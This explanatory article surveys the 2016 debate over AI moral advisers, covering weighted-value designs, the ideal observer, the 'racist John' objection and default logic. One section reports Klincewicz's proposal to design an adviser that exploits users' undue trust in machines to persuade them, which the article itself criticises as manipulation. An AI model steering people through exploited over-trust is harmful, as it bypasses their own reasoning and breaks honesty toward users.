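# Can AI systems give reliable moral advice? The 2016 debate over written rules, learning and skepticism

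## What a moral adviser is, and who was arguing about it in 2016

A moral adviser is a computer system that tells a person what they morally ought to do, or helps them work it out, and leaves the action to them. The idea belongs to machine ethics, the research field that tries to make machines reason or behave morally. In 2016 philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists argued about whether anyone could build a machine whose moral judgments deserved trust. They also argued about whether the builders should write moral principles into the machine or have it learn from human judgments. Most of them had robots and driverless cars in mind, but much of what they said also applies to advice.

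*Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (O'Neill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) describes a woman named Flora who is ordering lunch with friends who have been arguing about climate change, animal welfare and diet. She can have locally sourced roast beef, chicken that probably came from a factory farm, salmon, or a vegan quinoa dish. She usually orders whatever sounds most appetizing, but today she wants to do the right thing and doesn't know which dish that would be.

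To answer Flora, a machine would need facts, such as whether fish feel pain, how the farm treated its chickens, and which dish took the most resources to produce. If she mistakenly thinks that the local beef has a smaller carbon footprint than imported salmon, the machine would have to correct her. But facts alone don't produce a recommendation. The machine would also need a way to weigh a chicken's suffering against a kilo of carbon dioxide. It could get such weights from Flora, by asking her or inferring them from her past choices, or it could get them from other people or a moral theory. Even taking them from Flora, which seems the modest option, could mean copying a value she is about to drop, because she has just begun to doubt her assumption that ecosystems have only instrumental value.

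A machine can also give moral advice without giving a verdict. O'Neill and her co-authors imagine Flora wondering whether to eat a chicken that her grandmother has lovingly grilled. The machine only reminds her to think about how her grandmother would feel, because she has regretted not doing so in the past. Even a reminder like this takes some moral judgment, since the machine has to choose one consideration to mention out of many.

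### Advising and acting

Machine ethics developed around machines that act. Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006), in *Why Machine Ethics?*, started from the driverless trains then running at airports and on some metro lines, and asked what such a train should do if it could detect five railroad workers on one track and a child on the other. The train, like a driverless car, has to steer somewhere, and there is no time to consult anyone. Their other example was a credit card company's computer. Colin Allen had driven from Texas almost to the Pacific before trying the card, and the computer flagged the purchase as suspicious. He could not use the card for fuel until he telephoned a human agent, who removed the flag. The three authors expressly set advice aside, writing that they had no interest in "speculating about what life will be like when your counselor is a robot".

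Unlike the train, an adviser can do harm only if a person acts on its bad answers. Before acting, the person can ask for reasons, spot a missing fact or ignore the advice, but this safeguard helps only to the extent that people use it.

The adviser also has the harder job in another respect. Allen (2010), in *Morality and Artificial Intelligence*, an interview about his work with Wendell Wallach, separates "operational" from "functional" morality. With operational morality, the designers foresee the situations the machine will meet and fix the acceptable behavior in advance, which is feasible where the environment is closed and the options are few. With functional morality, the machine itself has to detect what is ethically relevant and choose accordingly. Operational morality might be enough for a train on a closed line for a long time, but it would not be enough for an adviser open to any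 question, because no designer can list what people will ask.

The field never drew a very sharp line between systems that advise people and systems that affect them directly. James Moor, a philosopher and one of the field's pioneers, counted software as a robot in his Philosophy Now article *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, and he did not exclude a computer "serving as an ethical advisor". Fisher, List and colleagues likewise note in *Engineering Moral Machines* that moral issues arise both when AI systems aid human decisions and when they affect people directly.

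### Writing morality in, or having the machine learn it

The vocabulary of the debate comes largely from Allen and Wallach. Allen is a philosopher of science and mind and, by his own account, not an ethicist. He got into the subject through a list, by a leading figure in artificial intelligence, of problems that philosophers could help with. He and an ethicist colleague, Gary Varner, asked whether a computer could carry out the moral theories of Kant or Bentham. That question became the "top-down" approach. *Artificial Morality*, a 2005 paper by Allen, Smit and Wallach, listed top-down, bottom-up and hybrid approaches in its subtitle. Wallach and Allen's book *Moral Machines* followed in 2009. Philosophy Now's review of the book places the discussion of top-down and bottom-up approaches in chapters six to eight.

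In the top-down approach, people write moral rules or a moral theory into a machine, which uses them to rank the available options by how acceptable they are. For example, a utilitarian program would estimate the good and bad effects of each dish on everyone affected, perhaps including animals, and recommend that Flora choose the dish with the best total.

In the bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral judgment from examples or feedback, without being given a moral theory. Its builders might collect many people's judgments about what one ought to eat and in what circumstances, and the machine would give Flora the answer that best fits those judgments. Early writers used the term more loosely. Wallach (2007) traced it to evolutionary theory, developmental psychology and theories of learning, and even to an engineer's ordinary fine-tuning. One hope was that moral tendencies might evolve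 again in artificial life forms, though Wallach warned that evolving any complex agent inside a computer is difficult.

The hybrid approach combines written principles with learning from cases. Allen thinks human morality already works this way. Nobody has time to compute all the consequences of an action, so people rely on dispositions to react in acceptable ways. Afterwards they compare those reactions with their principles and try to do better next time. The principles sometimes conflict, and he sees no higher principle that always resolves the conflict.

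Written rules are attractive because they make the moral commitments explicit and can help explain a decision. A reviewer of Wallach and Allen's 2009 book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews added that people find top-down systems easier to understand, and thought the book too doubtful about them. As evidence, the reviewer cited a program by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya that applied the doctrine of double effect to trolley problems. Roughly, this traditional principle permits some harms as side effects that it forbids as means. The program is a real but small success, because trolley problems, unlike Flora's lunch, come with their facts settled and their options listed.

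Top-down skepticism is the doubt that a machine applying written moral rules could give reliable advice. A top-down skeptic may still have high hopes for a machine that learns.

### What "reliable" could mean

Much of the disagreement depends on the meaning of "reliable", which has at least three senses. Advice has fidelity if it follows from the user's values. It has agreement if it matches the considered judgments of some group of people. It has correctness if it is morally right, whatever the user or the majority thinks.

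Fidelity, agreement and correctness can lead to different advice about Flora's lunch. Suppose that what she cares about most, on reflection, is supporting the farmers near her home. Most people in her country, having thought about it, believe that lunch raises no moral question and she may order what she likes. Suppose also that she and they are both mistaken, because it is wrong to eat an animal when there is a decent alternative. A machine with fidelity to her values would then recommend the beef, one that agreed with most people would tell her to order whatever she likes, and a correct one would recommend the quinoa. If an engineer told Flora that the machine was "95% reliable", she would learn almost nothing until she knew which of the three the engineer had measured.

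They also differ in how they can be checked. To test fidelity, one can show Flora the advice and the reasoning and ask whether she recognizes her own values in them. To test agreement, one can survey people. Correctness has no comparable test, so one can only rely on moral argument or hope that an answer careful people converge on is the right one.

Researchers have often picked one sense without much discussion. O'Neill and her co-authors confine themselves to a person who wants to improve by the standard of their own values, which is fidelity. Allen, Varner and Jason Zinser had earlier considered a "Moral Turing Test", which comes closer to agreement. An interrogator reads pairs of descriptions of morally significant actions, one by a human and one by a machine, with all identifying references removed. The machine fails if the interrogator picks it out more often than chance. The test's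 inventors worried that behaving indistinguishably from a human might be too low a standard. That worry makes sense only if there is something for a machine to get right beyond resembling people.

None of this matters in easy cases, but people seldom need advice about those. Allen points out, for example, that utilitarians, Kantians, Christians and Buddhists can all agree that stabbing a stranger on the train is bad.

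### The meetings of 2016

Five meetings that year give a fair picture of who was involved. The first was a workshop on AI, ethics and society in Phoenix on 13 February, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI research. According to Albrecht, Bouchard and colleagues (2016), in *Reports of the 2016 AAAI Workshop Program*, the talks covered topics from human-like morality for robots to why the technological singularity may never happen. The afternoon was for researchers with AI safety grants funded by a $10 million donation from Elon Musk. The advance schedule in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016) also lists a poster by Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison on using stories to teach human values to machines, a bottom-up proposal.

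AAAI's spring symposia followed at Stanford University on 21–23 March. *Reports of the AAAI 2016 Spring Symposium Series* (Amato, Amir and colleagues, 2017) lists seven, including one on ethics in non-human agents. AAAI collected that symposium's fourteen papers in *Ethical and Moral Considerations in Non-Human Agents* (2016). One of them, by Lily Frank and Michał Klincewicz, is about metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether they can be true. Klincewicz later wrote the Flora example with two co-authors.

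The most concentrated discussion took place from 29 May to 3 June at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science retreat in south-west Germany. Schloss Dagstuhl's *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016) lists 26 participants, including Moor, the machine ethics pioneers Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, the logician John Horty and the philosopher Christian List. In an account from the last day, also titled *Engineering Moral Agents* (2016), the organizer Winfield mentions computer scientists, logicians, engineers and several kinds of philosopher, but only one psychologist.

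The participants compared a "constraint-based" (top-down) approach with a "training" (bottom-up) approach. According to Fisher and colleagues, the main advantage of constraints is that engineers can, at least in principle, use formal verification to prove that the machine's moral reasoning works as intended. But moral rules are vague, depend on context and conflict with each other, and nobody has a complete formal statement of common-sense morality. Training avoids this problem because a machine would learn morality from a rich enough database of moral problems, each with its target judgment, much as a learning system learns to recognize cancer cells in medical images. But training is slow and prone to error, even moral philosophers disagree about which judgments belong in the database, and the finished system may be unable to explain its choices. The group said little about hybrids, except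 that their advantages and disadvantages were less clear.

The assessment of training deserves some caution because machine-learning researchers, who knew most about it, were mostly absent. The organizers conceded that the machine-learning community was "severely under-represented".

Two further points from Dagstuhl bear more on advice than on robots. Kai Spiekermann, of the London School of Economics, observed that nobody expects people to have a complete moral code either. They agree on clear cases, argue about the rest, and count as moral agents partly because they can reason and justify their choices. So perhaps builders should aim for those abilities rather than wait for a complete code. The group also noticed that rival moral theories can recommend the same action for different reasons, and left open whether a machine needs to get the reasons right as well as the action. Perhaps a driverless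 car doesn't need to. But Flora will have to choose from another menu tomorrow, and being told to order the quinoa without being told why won't help her much with that.

Michael Wooldridge, Peter Millican, Christopher Megone and Paula Boddington organized a workshop on ethics for AI, held on 9 July just before the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in New York. The program in the University of Oxford's *Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists Francesca Rossi of IBM and the University of Padova on moral preferences and Nate Soares on how machines might learn values. Many of the same people appeared at more than one of the year's events. Rossi was also on the program in Phoenix and in October, and Joanna Bryson had papers at this workshop and both AAAI events.

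The last meeting, on 14 and 15 October at New York University, had the most philosophers and the widest range of topics, from autonomous weapons to the rights of artificial minds. One session was on building morality into machines. There the philosopher Peter Railton proposed asking what capacities and experience a robot would need to learn ethics, instead of how to build ethics into it. Wallach, speaking the next day, said one of moral philosophy's failures was that it could not supply an algorithm for moral judgment, but he warned engineers against throwing out the language of ethics. Rossi's talk came closest to the idea of an adviser. She argued that people often decide badly because of cognitive biases and trouble handling data, and that decision support systems could help them. She said people would trust such systems only if they had ethical principles embedded in them, and she thought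 it was not yet clear how to combine a person's preferences with morality.

### What machines could do in 2016

By 2016, researchers had built very little compared with their ambitions. Schloss Dagstuhl called most work in the field up to then "exploratory and speculative". Some constraint-based systems and some trained ones existed, but Fisher and colleagues describe these as typically proofs of concept. Nobody had a machine that could take Flora's question in her own words, find the relevant facts and give her a reasoned answer. Because the debate was about systems that did not exist, participants could make strong claims for or against a method with little risk of having them tested.

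Six years later this had hardly changed. O'Neill and colleagues pointed to investment services that leave out weapons or tobacco companies on request, and to apps with information about restaurants or clothing brands. They knew of no system that let users tailor its recommendations to their moral values in any detail, and they called existing efforts to have machines learn a person's values "very rudimentary". Their chapter came out in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text of its own. Anyone could now type in Flora's question and get an answer within moments.

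## Advisers that apply the user's own values

Part of Flora's trouble at lunch was that she had begun to doubt her values, but many people know what they care about and still fail to act on it. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes someone who wants to recycle an empty cup but doesn't know what it is made of, or whether the contents of the nearest bin get recycled. She has no time to find out, so she often puts the cup in the wrong place. Shoppers who care about hens may choose eggs by the picture on the box. Governments have similar lapses. In the 1990s, plague outbreaks in India and Zaire led to military quarantines, while HIV, tuberculosis and malaria did not, although those diseases had higher rates of illness and death.

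Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu, both philosophers at Oxford, identify three weaknesses in how people make and act on moral judgments. People miss or ignore relevant facts. Their judgments can conflict with their principles, as when racist intuitions distort the judgments of people who sincerely believe in equality. They also may not act on a good judgment. For example, someone who opposes violence can become aggressive when their blood sugar is low.

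None of these failures is a mistake about what matters, so a machine could help to correct them while taking its values from the user, and nobody would first have to settle which moral theory is true. This is the best argument for such an adviser, and Savulescu had already made it with Hannah Maslen in *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence* (2015). They were answering critics of moral enhancement, the project of making people morally better by drugs or other means. The critics said the project must fail because people can't agree on what right action is. Savulescu and Maslen thought this might be a problem for some biomedical methods, but a machine tailored to each user would leave people's differing values in place. Such an adviser is meant to be faithful to the user's values, and users can check for themselves whether it is.

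### A list of values and a number for each

Savulescu and Maslen's machine has four parts. An environment monitor tracks conditions that affect how well the user reasons. *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara and Deckers, 2019) lists some of these: too little sleep, a long time since the last meal, hormone levels, drugs, heat and noise. A prompter takes the user through questions about the decision. O'Neill and colleagues quote two: whether the act would cross a line the user had promised not to cross, and whether the user expects to feel shame or remorse afterwards. An adviser recommends a course of action, and an observer watches what the user does.

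The adviser starts from a list of values. Savulescu and Maslen suggest nine: respecting other people's autonomy, helping others, not harming them, fairness, legality, protecting the environment, family and other close relationships, keeping commitments, and maximizing net utility (ensuring that overall benefits outweigh overall drawbacks). The user gives each value a weight between 0 and 1. The machine then scores each of the user's options on how far it would uphold or compromise each value, from 1 (fully upholds it) to -1 (fully compromises it). The weights amplify or shrink these scores, and the machine suggests the best option. *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement* (Klincewicz 2016) quotes this description at length. The quoted passage contains no formula, but one natural reading is that the machine multiplies each score by its weight and adds up the results.

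Suppose an employee discovers that her firm is dumping waste in a river, and the law forbids her to pass on the documents that prove it. She can leak them (option A) or keep quiet (option B). She cares very much about not harming others, somewhat about the law and not at all about the environment. These weights come from an illustration by Savulescu and Maslen, but the case and the scores are made up.

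| Value | Her weight | A: leak | B: keep quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not harming others | 1 | 0.5 | -0.2 |
| Legality | 0.5 | -1 | 1 |
| Protecting the environment | 0 | 1 | -1 |
| Weighted total | | 0 | 0.3 |

The machine recommends keeping quiet. If she lowers the weight for legality to 0.2, leaking scores 0.3 and keeping quiet scores 0. The advice changes at a weight of 0.35, and few people could say confidently whether the law matters to them at 0.3 or 0.4. If she instead left legality at 0.5 but started giving the environment a weight above 0.15, the machine would also recommend leaking.

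The user's weights can reverse the advice, but she isn't the only one deciding. Somebody has to judge how badly a leak compromises legality. If the machine scored it at -0.3, perhaps because a whistleblower law partly covers her, option A would total 0.35 and win at her original weights. The designers also choose the rule for combining the numbers. They might think it wrong to trade values off so freely, and have the machine reject any option that fully compromises a value the user holds. It would then reject the leak for anyone who gave legality any weight. The list of values matters too, because "not harming others" and "maximizing net utility" overlap, and a user who ticks both may count the same harm twice.

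The design is still useful despite these choices, because the employee could inspect and dispute every number, which is more than most human advisers offer. But the choices are moral ones that her weights don't determine.

A system that learns by observing the user has a different problem. According to Klincewicz, it would adjust its settings to reflect what the user does, so if she repeatedly put legality ahead of fairness, it would give legality more weight. But the argument for using such a system was that people often fall short of their values. If an employee keeps quiet because she is frightened, and the system treats her silence as evidence of respect for the law, its standards will drop to match her lapses.

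### The ideal observer

Giubilini and Savulescu's paper came out in December 2017, but the newest works it cites are from 2015. It builds directly on the earlier design, and what it adds is mainly philosophical. Giubilini and Savulescu present their "artificial moral advisor" as a version of the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952.

According to Firth's theory, calling an act right roughly means that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, for example with approval. The observer knows all the non-moral facts ("omniscient") and can imagine and use all of them at once ("omnipercipient"). It is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal person. One standard objection was that no human comes close to this description, and Giubilini and Savulescu answer that a machine might get closer.

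Firth made his observer omniscient because picking out the morally relevant facts would have presupposed an account of morality, which is what he was trying to define. But a working machine can't gather every fact, so it needs a test of relevance, and Giubilini and Savulescu take that test from the user. The machine looks up how the restaurant's suppliers treat animals if she cares about animal welfare, or what the waiters earn if she cares about wages.

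The machine keeps three of the other features. It is consistent, because the same values and relevant facts will produce the same advice. It is dispassionate, because it has no emotions. It is disinterested, because it favors no person or outcome unless the user tells it to. The machine is not a normal person, but its user is, and Giubilini and Savulescu attribute the last feature, normality, to the two together.

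Letting the user decide what is relevant also means giving up what Firth called absolutism. An absolute observer's statements contain no hidden reference to particular people, such as "I like" or "some people think". The artificial advisor's statements always contain a hidden reference to the user's principles, so "you ought to go to that restaurant" is short for "if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant". Giubilini and Savulescu willingly accept this because they want the machine to respect people's autonomy as moral judges.

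Relying on the user's values weakens the advisor's authority more than its proponents suggest. In Firth's theory, the ideal observer's reaction determines what is right, and that reaction has authority because the observer is knowledgeable and impartial. The artificial advisor has no reaction of its own. It supplies facts and calculation, while the approval comes from the user, who is as partial as ever. Even disinterestedness becomes optional, since an egoist can instruct the advisor to put him first, and it will do so consistently and without passion. The advisor might still be extremely useful as a very well-informed assistant, but its advice lacks the claim to correctness that an ideal observer's judgments would have.

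### Autonomy and emotion

Giubilini and Savulescu claim that the advisor would increase the user's autonomy as well as respect it. The user chooses the principles and can reject the advice, and following it helps her live more as she intends. For users who can't state their principles, the machine would derive a set of rules from their answers to questions about what they think is appropriate in various situations. It could also rank all the options by how well they comply with those rules, so that the user sees more than one recommendation.

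Another suggestion is meant for people who just want to be, say, good Catholics but don't know what that requires in a given case. They could choose a version of the machine that Catholic experts had filled with Catholic principles, and a utilitarian could use one that a utilitarian philosopher had helped to program. The user still chooses the authority but leaves most of the values to it. People have always done this with priests and teachers, and it may be perfectly reasonable. However, it is much less like applying one's own values than setting the weights oneself.

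Many philosophers and psychologists think emotion is essential to morality, but Giubilini and Savulescu argue that a dispassionate adviser could do what emotions do for people making moral decisions. Emotions serve as shortcuts when there is no time to calculate, and they draw attention to things that may matter morally. Disgust, for instance, might alert someone to antisocial behavior such as heavy drinking in public. But it also predicts condemnation of homosexuality, where Giubilini and Savulescu think it doesn't necessarily track anything morally relevant. In their view, a machine could do the calculation instead of relying on a shortcut, and could flag the relevant features without the prejudice.

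Giubilini and Savulescu concede more about two other roles that emotions play. On one view, which goes back to David Hume, believing that something is wrong partly consists in disapproving of it, and no machine can disapprove on the user's behalf. Emotions also turn judgment into action. Some people with brain damage know how they ought to behave but don't behave that way, because they no longer feel emotions such as sympathy and guilt. The machine could at most help indirectly. It might detect that the user's blood sugar is low and suggest putting off an argument with her husband, or tell her when compassion or anger would be the right response. They also mention training people to change their own brain activity, but admit that research on this is at an early stage.

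They deal with attention too quickly. Their machine would point out whatever is relevant by the user's existing standards, but emotions sometimes show people that their standards have left something out. Flora, as O'Neill and colleagues imagine her, might hear a friend describe factory farms and decide that she has always given animals too little weight. A machine using her old weights would have had no basis for raising the subject.

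### Can the user's values improve?

Giubilini and Savulescu use the idea of reflective equilibrium to answer the worry that the machine would freeze a person's values. People reach this state by adjusting their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. A person can do this within one moral outlook, which is the narrow kind, or also weigh that outlook against its rivals, which is the wide kind.

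They expect the machine to give some advice that strikes the user as wrong, and they count this as a strength. Suppose she tells it that she wants to help others as effectively and impartially as possible, and it advises her to give half her income to charity. She had thought giving that much was admirable but optional. Now she might decide that it is a duty, or settle on a third of her income instead. Either way, she would reach narrow reflective equilibrium. Or she might conclude that utilitarianism is too demanding and adopt a milder view, on which she must help others when the sacrifice is not too great. That would move her toward wide reflective equilibrium, and the machine can store her new principles for next time.

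This plausibly describes how people revise their views, but nothing in the process distinguishes learning from making excuses. The woman who goes from half to a third may have found a flaw in her principle, or she may simply want to keep more of her money. The machine can show her that her principle and her intuition conflict, but it doesn't tell her which one to revise.

Lara and Deckers doubt that most users would get even this far. They call such designs "auxiliary enhancement" and object that once the user has entered her values, she can only accept or reject the result. She need not understand how the advice follows from her values, so if the machine broke down, she might decide no better than before. She also has little reason to question the values themselves, and may question them less if she thinks a reliable machine supports her decisions. Lara and Deckers report that Savulescu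 and Maslen had already admitted the machine might encourage deference rather than "deeper reflection". Experiments would be needed to show whether users of real systems do reflect less, and neither side offered any.

Giubilini and Savulescu later criticized their own designs on related grounds. In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (2024), they and three co-authors wrote that existing proposals wrongly assume that a person's values are fixed and that she can discover them mostly by looking inward. People often find out what they value by seeing what they choose, and their choices change them. They therefore propose a language model that adapts to one person's writings, conversations and behavior, and infers her values from these. Their example is Alex, who cares about family and loyalty but has taken a job with long hours. The system would detect from her calendar that she is visiting her parents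 less often, and that her career now seems to matter more to her than it did a year ago. It would then ask her whether she intends this.

That last step deals with the problem of the observer, in principle. A growing gap between visits could mean a lapse or a change of mind, and the system lets Alex say which. Giubilini and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested such models for giving personal moral guidance.

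### Filters for bad values

A machine that applies any user's values would also apply a psychopath's. In response to this objection, Giubilini and Savulescu propose that a pool of moral experts install "moral filters" that limit which principles a user can enter and what the machine can advise. For example, the filters might prevent it from ever recommending killing or stealing.

Giubilini and Savulescu argue that such filters can be justified without first refuting relativism. Liberal societies already enforce tolerance and the protection of life on people who reject both, for the practical reason that people have to live together. The filters would sometimes give the wrong result, since killing can be permissible in defense of others and stealing can save someone from starvation. They reply that such cases are very rare, and that users who know about the gap are no worse off in those cases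 than they would be without the machine. That reply is reasonable for killing. But a filter on a more disputed matter, such as abortion or assisted dying, would affect far more people, and experts disagree about what it should rule out.

The authors don't think relativism is defensible. They call the relativist adviser a "practical first step towards non-relativism", and hope that later versions will report what admired people chose in similar situations and lead users toward more objective moral codes. They say the ideal version would be an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". A user who bought the adviser because it would apply her own values might feel misled.

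### Racist John

Klincewicz objects that the user's own values are the problem. In his example, John, a white American, sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person. John should at least report it, but he doesn't, because he grew up among racist parents, friends and neighbors and shares their bias against Chinese people.

Klincewicz reconsiders the scene with John using the four-part machine. He allows that the extra information might help if John's bias is unconscious. But suppose John knows his reasons and stands by them. John learns from the environment monitor, which Klincewicz takes to report on the user's surroundings, that the victim is Chinese, and he treats this as a reason not to intervene. He also learns from the prompter that the officer is breaking the law. He finds this helpful to know but still does nothing.

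The adviser does somewhat better. John sincerely gives fairness and benevolence the maximum weight, so the machine may well recommend that he report the officer. But he explains the advice away by telling himself that, although he cares a great deal about justice, Chinese people are different and don't count here. If the system lowered his weight for justice because he had failed to act, he would protest. Klincewicz compares this to the lynch mob in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920, which went ahead even after police officers told its members that they were breaking the law. He concludes that people with such a machine would "go on doing whatever they were doing".

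Savulescu and Maslen respond that they are pluralists, not relativists. A relativist has to allow that any value, however abhorrent, could turn out to be moral, while a pluralist can rule some values out and still hold that there are many, which no single theory captures. They write that common human morality "does require some objective standards". Klincewicz accepts that this clears them of relativism but denies that it would make John any better.

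He is right, and the way the design scores options helps explain why. A standard for acceptable values would exclude a user who entered "racial purity" but not John, because the values on his list are impeccable. His mistake is about whom justice protects, which he is never asked to enter, so the scores have to include that judgment. To recommend a report, the machine must treat the abuse of a Chinese person as a serious breach of justice, which John does not. If it scored the options by justice as John understands it, it would advise him to walk on, in full agreement with his own view.

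Objective standards can therefore help in a case like John's only if the builders put them into the scoring, where they override the user's understanding of his values. That may well be right, but the machine then partly applies the builders' morality, which they have to defend to users who disagree.

John's refusal to listen is a weaker objection. A doctor isn't unreliable because a patient keeps smoking, and Klincewicz expects that John would probably also resist the machine Klincewicz proposes instead, which argues from moral theories. The case counts heavily against the hope that such advisers could make people in general much more moral. It counts much less against their use by someone who believes in equality and knows that her intuitions sometimes mislead her, because she has asked to be corrected.

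## Advisers that reason from written moral principles

Klincewicz proposes a machine that would advise John using principles from moral theory instead of John's own. If John asks whether he should report the police officer, it would answer yes or no and give reasons. It might start from Kant's ethics, utilitarianism or John Rawls's theory of justice, add some premises that hardly anyone disputes, and conclude that keeping quiet is wrong. Klincewicz leaves open which theory it should use. It could pick the one closest to the user's outlook, or give an argument from each.

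The argument may not persuade John, but Klincewicz thinks it would take away his excuse that Chinese people are a special case, because Kant's ethics and utilitarianism arguably allow no such exceptions. John would have to accept the conclusion, reject the theory, or knowingly hold contradictory beliefs. If he cares about morality and responds to reasons at all, he has a real chance of changing his mind.

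Users can also check a machine's arguments, an advantage Klincewicz doesn't emphasize much. Suppose Flora asks about the chicken, and the machine replies that the farm caused the bird a lot of suffering, that the quinoa is nearly as good, and that it is wrong to cause a lot of suffering for a small benefit. She can look into the first claim, taste the quinoa and think about the principle, without knowing whether the machine is reliable in general. This is probably the best reason to want an adviser that works from written principles.

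### Trust and persuasion

Klincewicz puts more weight on trust. Emotions and social biases interfere with people's trust in each other, whereas their trust in a machine depends more on its past performance. He infers that John might accept an argument from a machine even if he would reject it from a person. Research he cites also found that people sometimes trust automated systems too much, and he suggests designing the adviser to exploit this.

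That claim goes far beyond the evidence. People trust autopilots because everyone can see whether the plane lands safely, but there is no comparable record for a moral adviser.

Critics could also call the proposal paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with people against their will for their own good. John may see his racist beliefs as part of who he is, and some critics of moral enhancement insist that people must stay free to go wrong. Klincewicz replies that the machine persuades John without coercing him, so the decision remains his.

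But people can also use reasons to manipulate. Klincewicz quotes the philosopher George Tsai, who describes how someone might exploit a listener's neuroses, overwhelm her with relevant information, or stress some facts and leave out others. Tsai adds that even honest persuasion can be disrespectful if it expresses a low opinion of the listener or gives her no chance to think for herself. Klincewicz answers that a machine has no opinion of anyone, that this machine invites John to deliberate, and that John presumably chose to use it.

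This is a good defense of a machine that sets out its arguments and lets John think about them, but it doesn't fit well with the appeal to trust. If John gives in because he overrates machines, the reasons haven't persuaded him, and designers who planned that effect have manipulated him, whether or not the machine has attitudes. Choosing the theory most likely to move him raises a similar worry, because a machine that showed him a utilitarian argument and withheld a Kantian one for the opposite conclusion would be leaving out something relevant. Klincewicz would do better to drop the appeal to undeserved trust, since an argument that John can check is worth having wherever it comes from.

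### Putting a theory into a usable form

Klincewicz admits that the technology faces formidable obstacles, and he doesn't explain how a machine would derive its arguments. One of the two discussion groups at Dagstuhl worked on part of this problem: how to write a moral theory in a form that a machine can apply. Fisher and colleagues report that the group considered methods from decision theory and logic, and a newer method by Franz Dietrich and Christian List.

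Decision theory suits utilitarianism. The programmer defines a utility function for each person affected, which assigns a number to how well off that person would be in each outcome. The machine multiplies each number by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results.

The group's report illustrates moral reasoning with a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Jones is lying in a television station's transmitter room with equipment on his arm, getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, the station would have to go off the air for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that won't end for another hour. His injury won't get worse if he waits. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that Jones would lose a million units of utility from another hour of shocks and each viewer would lose one unit from the interruption. A utilitarian machine would advise the station to rescue him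 if 900,000 people were watching and to leave him there if two million were. Many people think the size of the audience shouldn't matter at all. The theory has this problem whether or not it is written down, but writing it down makes the problem obvious.

The computer scientist Joseph Halpern reminded the group that a machine also has limited information and limited time to calculate. The participants wondered whether simple rules might sometimes do better than trying to find the best outcome.

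Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express duties without adding up anyone's welfare. It can represent several rival theories, so choosing the logic doesn't settle which theory the machine will apply.

Not every moral theory can be put into the decision-theoretic format by ranking all possible options and having the machine choose the highest one available. Dietrich and List (2017) show this in *What Matters and How it Matters* with an example from Amartya Sen. At a dinner party, it is greedy to take the biggest piece of cake. If there is a big, a medium and a small piece, a polite guest may take the medium or the small one. If there are only the medium and small pieces, she must take the small one. The medium piece has to rank level with the small one in the first case and below it in the second, so no single ranking gives both answers.

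Dietrich and List represent a theory as a specification of which properties of the options matter in each context, together with a ranking of sets of those properties. For the cake, the property that matters is being the biggest piece on offer, and options without it rank above options with it. The medium piece has this property only when the big one is gone, so the machine gets both cases right. This format covers a very large class of theories. For example, a theory is consequentialist if only properties of consequences ever matter, and universalist if the same properties matter in every context.

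The main benefit of this format for an adviser is that it records reasons as well as verdicts. Dietrich and List mention Derek Parfit's view that the best versions of Kantian ethics, consequentialism and Scanlon's contractualism largely agree about what to do but differ about why. If Parfit is right, a machine like Klincewicz's could often offer several arguments for the same conclusion. Otherwise, its builders would need another rule for cases where the theories disagree.

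### A promise and a drowning friend

Most moral rules have exceptions, and the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced default logic in 1980 to handle rules of this kind. A default rule supports its conclusion unless something defeats it. Horty (2012) developed the logic into a general account of how reasons support actions, and he presented related work at Dagstuhl.

Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give a case that shows how it works. You have promised to meet Emma for lunch, and on the way you see your friend Max drowning in a canal. You can't do both. A programmer could write two rules:

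1. If you have promised to meet someone for lunch, meet them.
2. If a friend is drowning, rescue him and skip lunch.

The programmer also gives rule 2 priority over rule 1.

Horty, in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons*, defines what happens next. A rule is triggered if its "if" part follows from the facts and the conclusions accepted so far. It is conflicted if those accepted conclusions contradict its own conclusion. It is defeated if a stronger triggered rule has a conclusion that contradicts its own. A rule is binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated. The machine looks for a stable set of rules, which means that accepting exactly those rules makes exactly those rules binding. (Horty also excludes rules that support themselves in a circle, which doesn't matter here.)

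| Rules accepted | Rules that are then binding | Stable? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Rule 2 | No |
| Rule 1 | None | No |
| Rule 2 | Rule 2 | Yes |
| Rules 1 and 2 | None | No |

Only one set is stable, so the machine tells you to rescue Max and skip lunch. If you ask why, it can cite the rule, the fact that triggered it and the priority.

Without the priority, accepting either rule 1 or rule 2 alone would be stable. Horty discusses several responses to such ties, though none would be much help to someone deciding what to do beside a canal. The machine could pick one set arbitrarily, report both actions as things you ought to do, or endorse only what the two sets have in common.

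The exact wording of the rules also matters. Suppose the programmer had shortened rule 2 to "rescue him" and listed the impossibility of doing both as a fact. By Horty's definition here, rule 2 would no longer defeat rule 1, because "rescue Max" doesn't by itself contradict "meet Emma". The priority would have no effect, and the two rules would be tied again. This is easy to fix once someone notices it.

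Default logic can also exclude a consideration from a decision, which the weights in Savulescu and Maslen's design can't easily do. Horty takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz in which Colin is deciding whether to send his son to private school. The school would give the boy a good education, but choosing it would undermine public education. Colin has promised to consider only his son's interests. The promise removes the effect on public education from the decision, however important that effect is, without itself counting for or against the school. In Horty's system, one rule can do this by switching off another.

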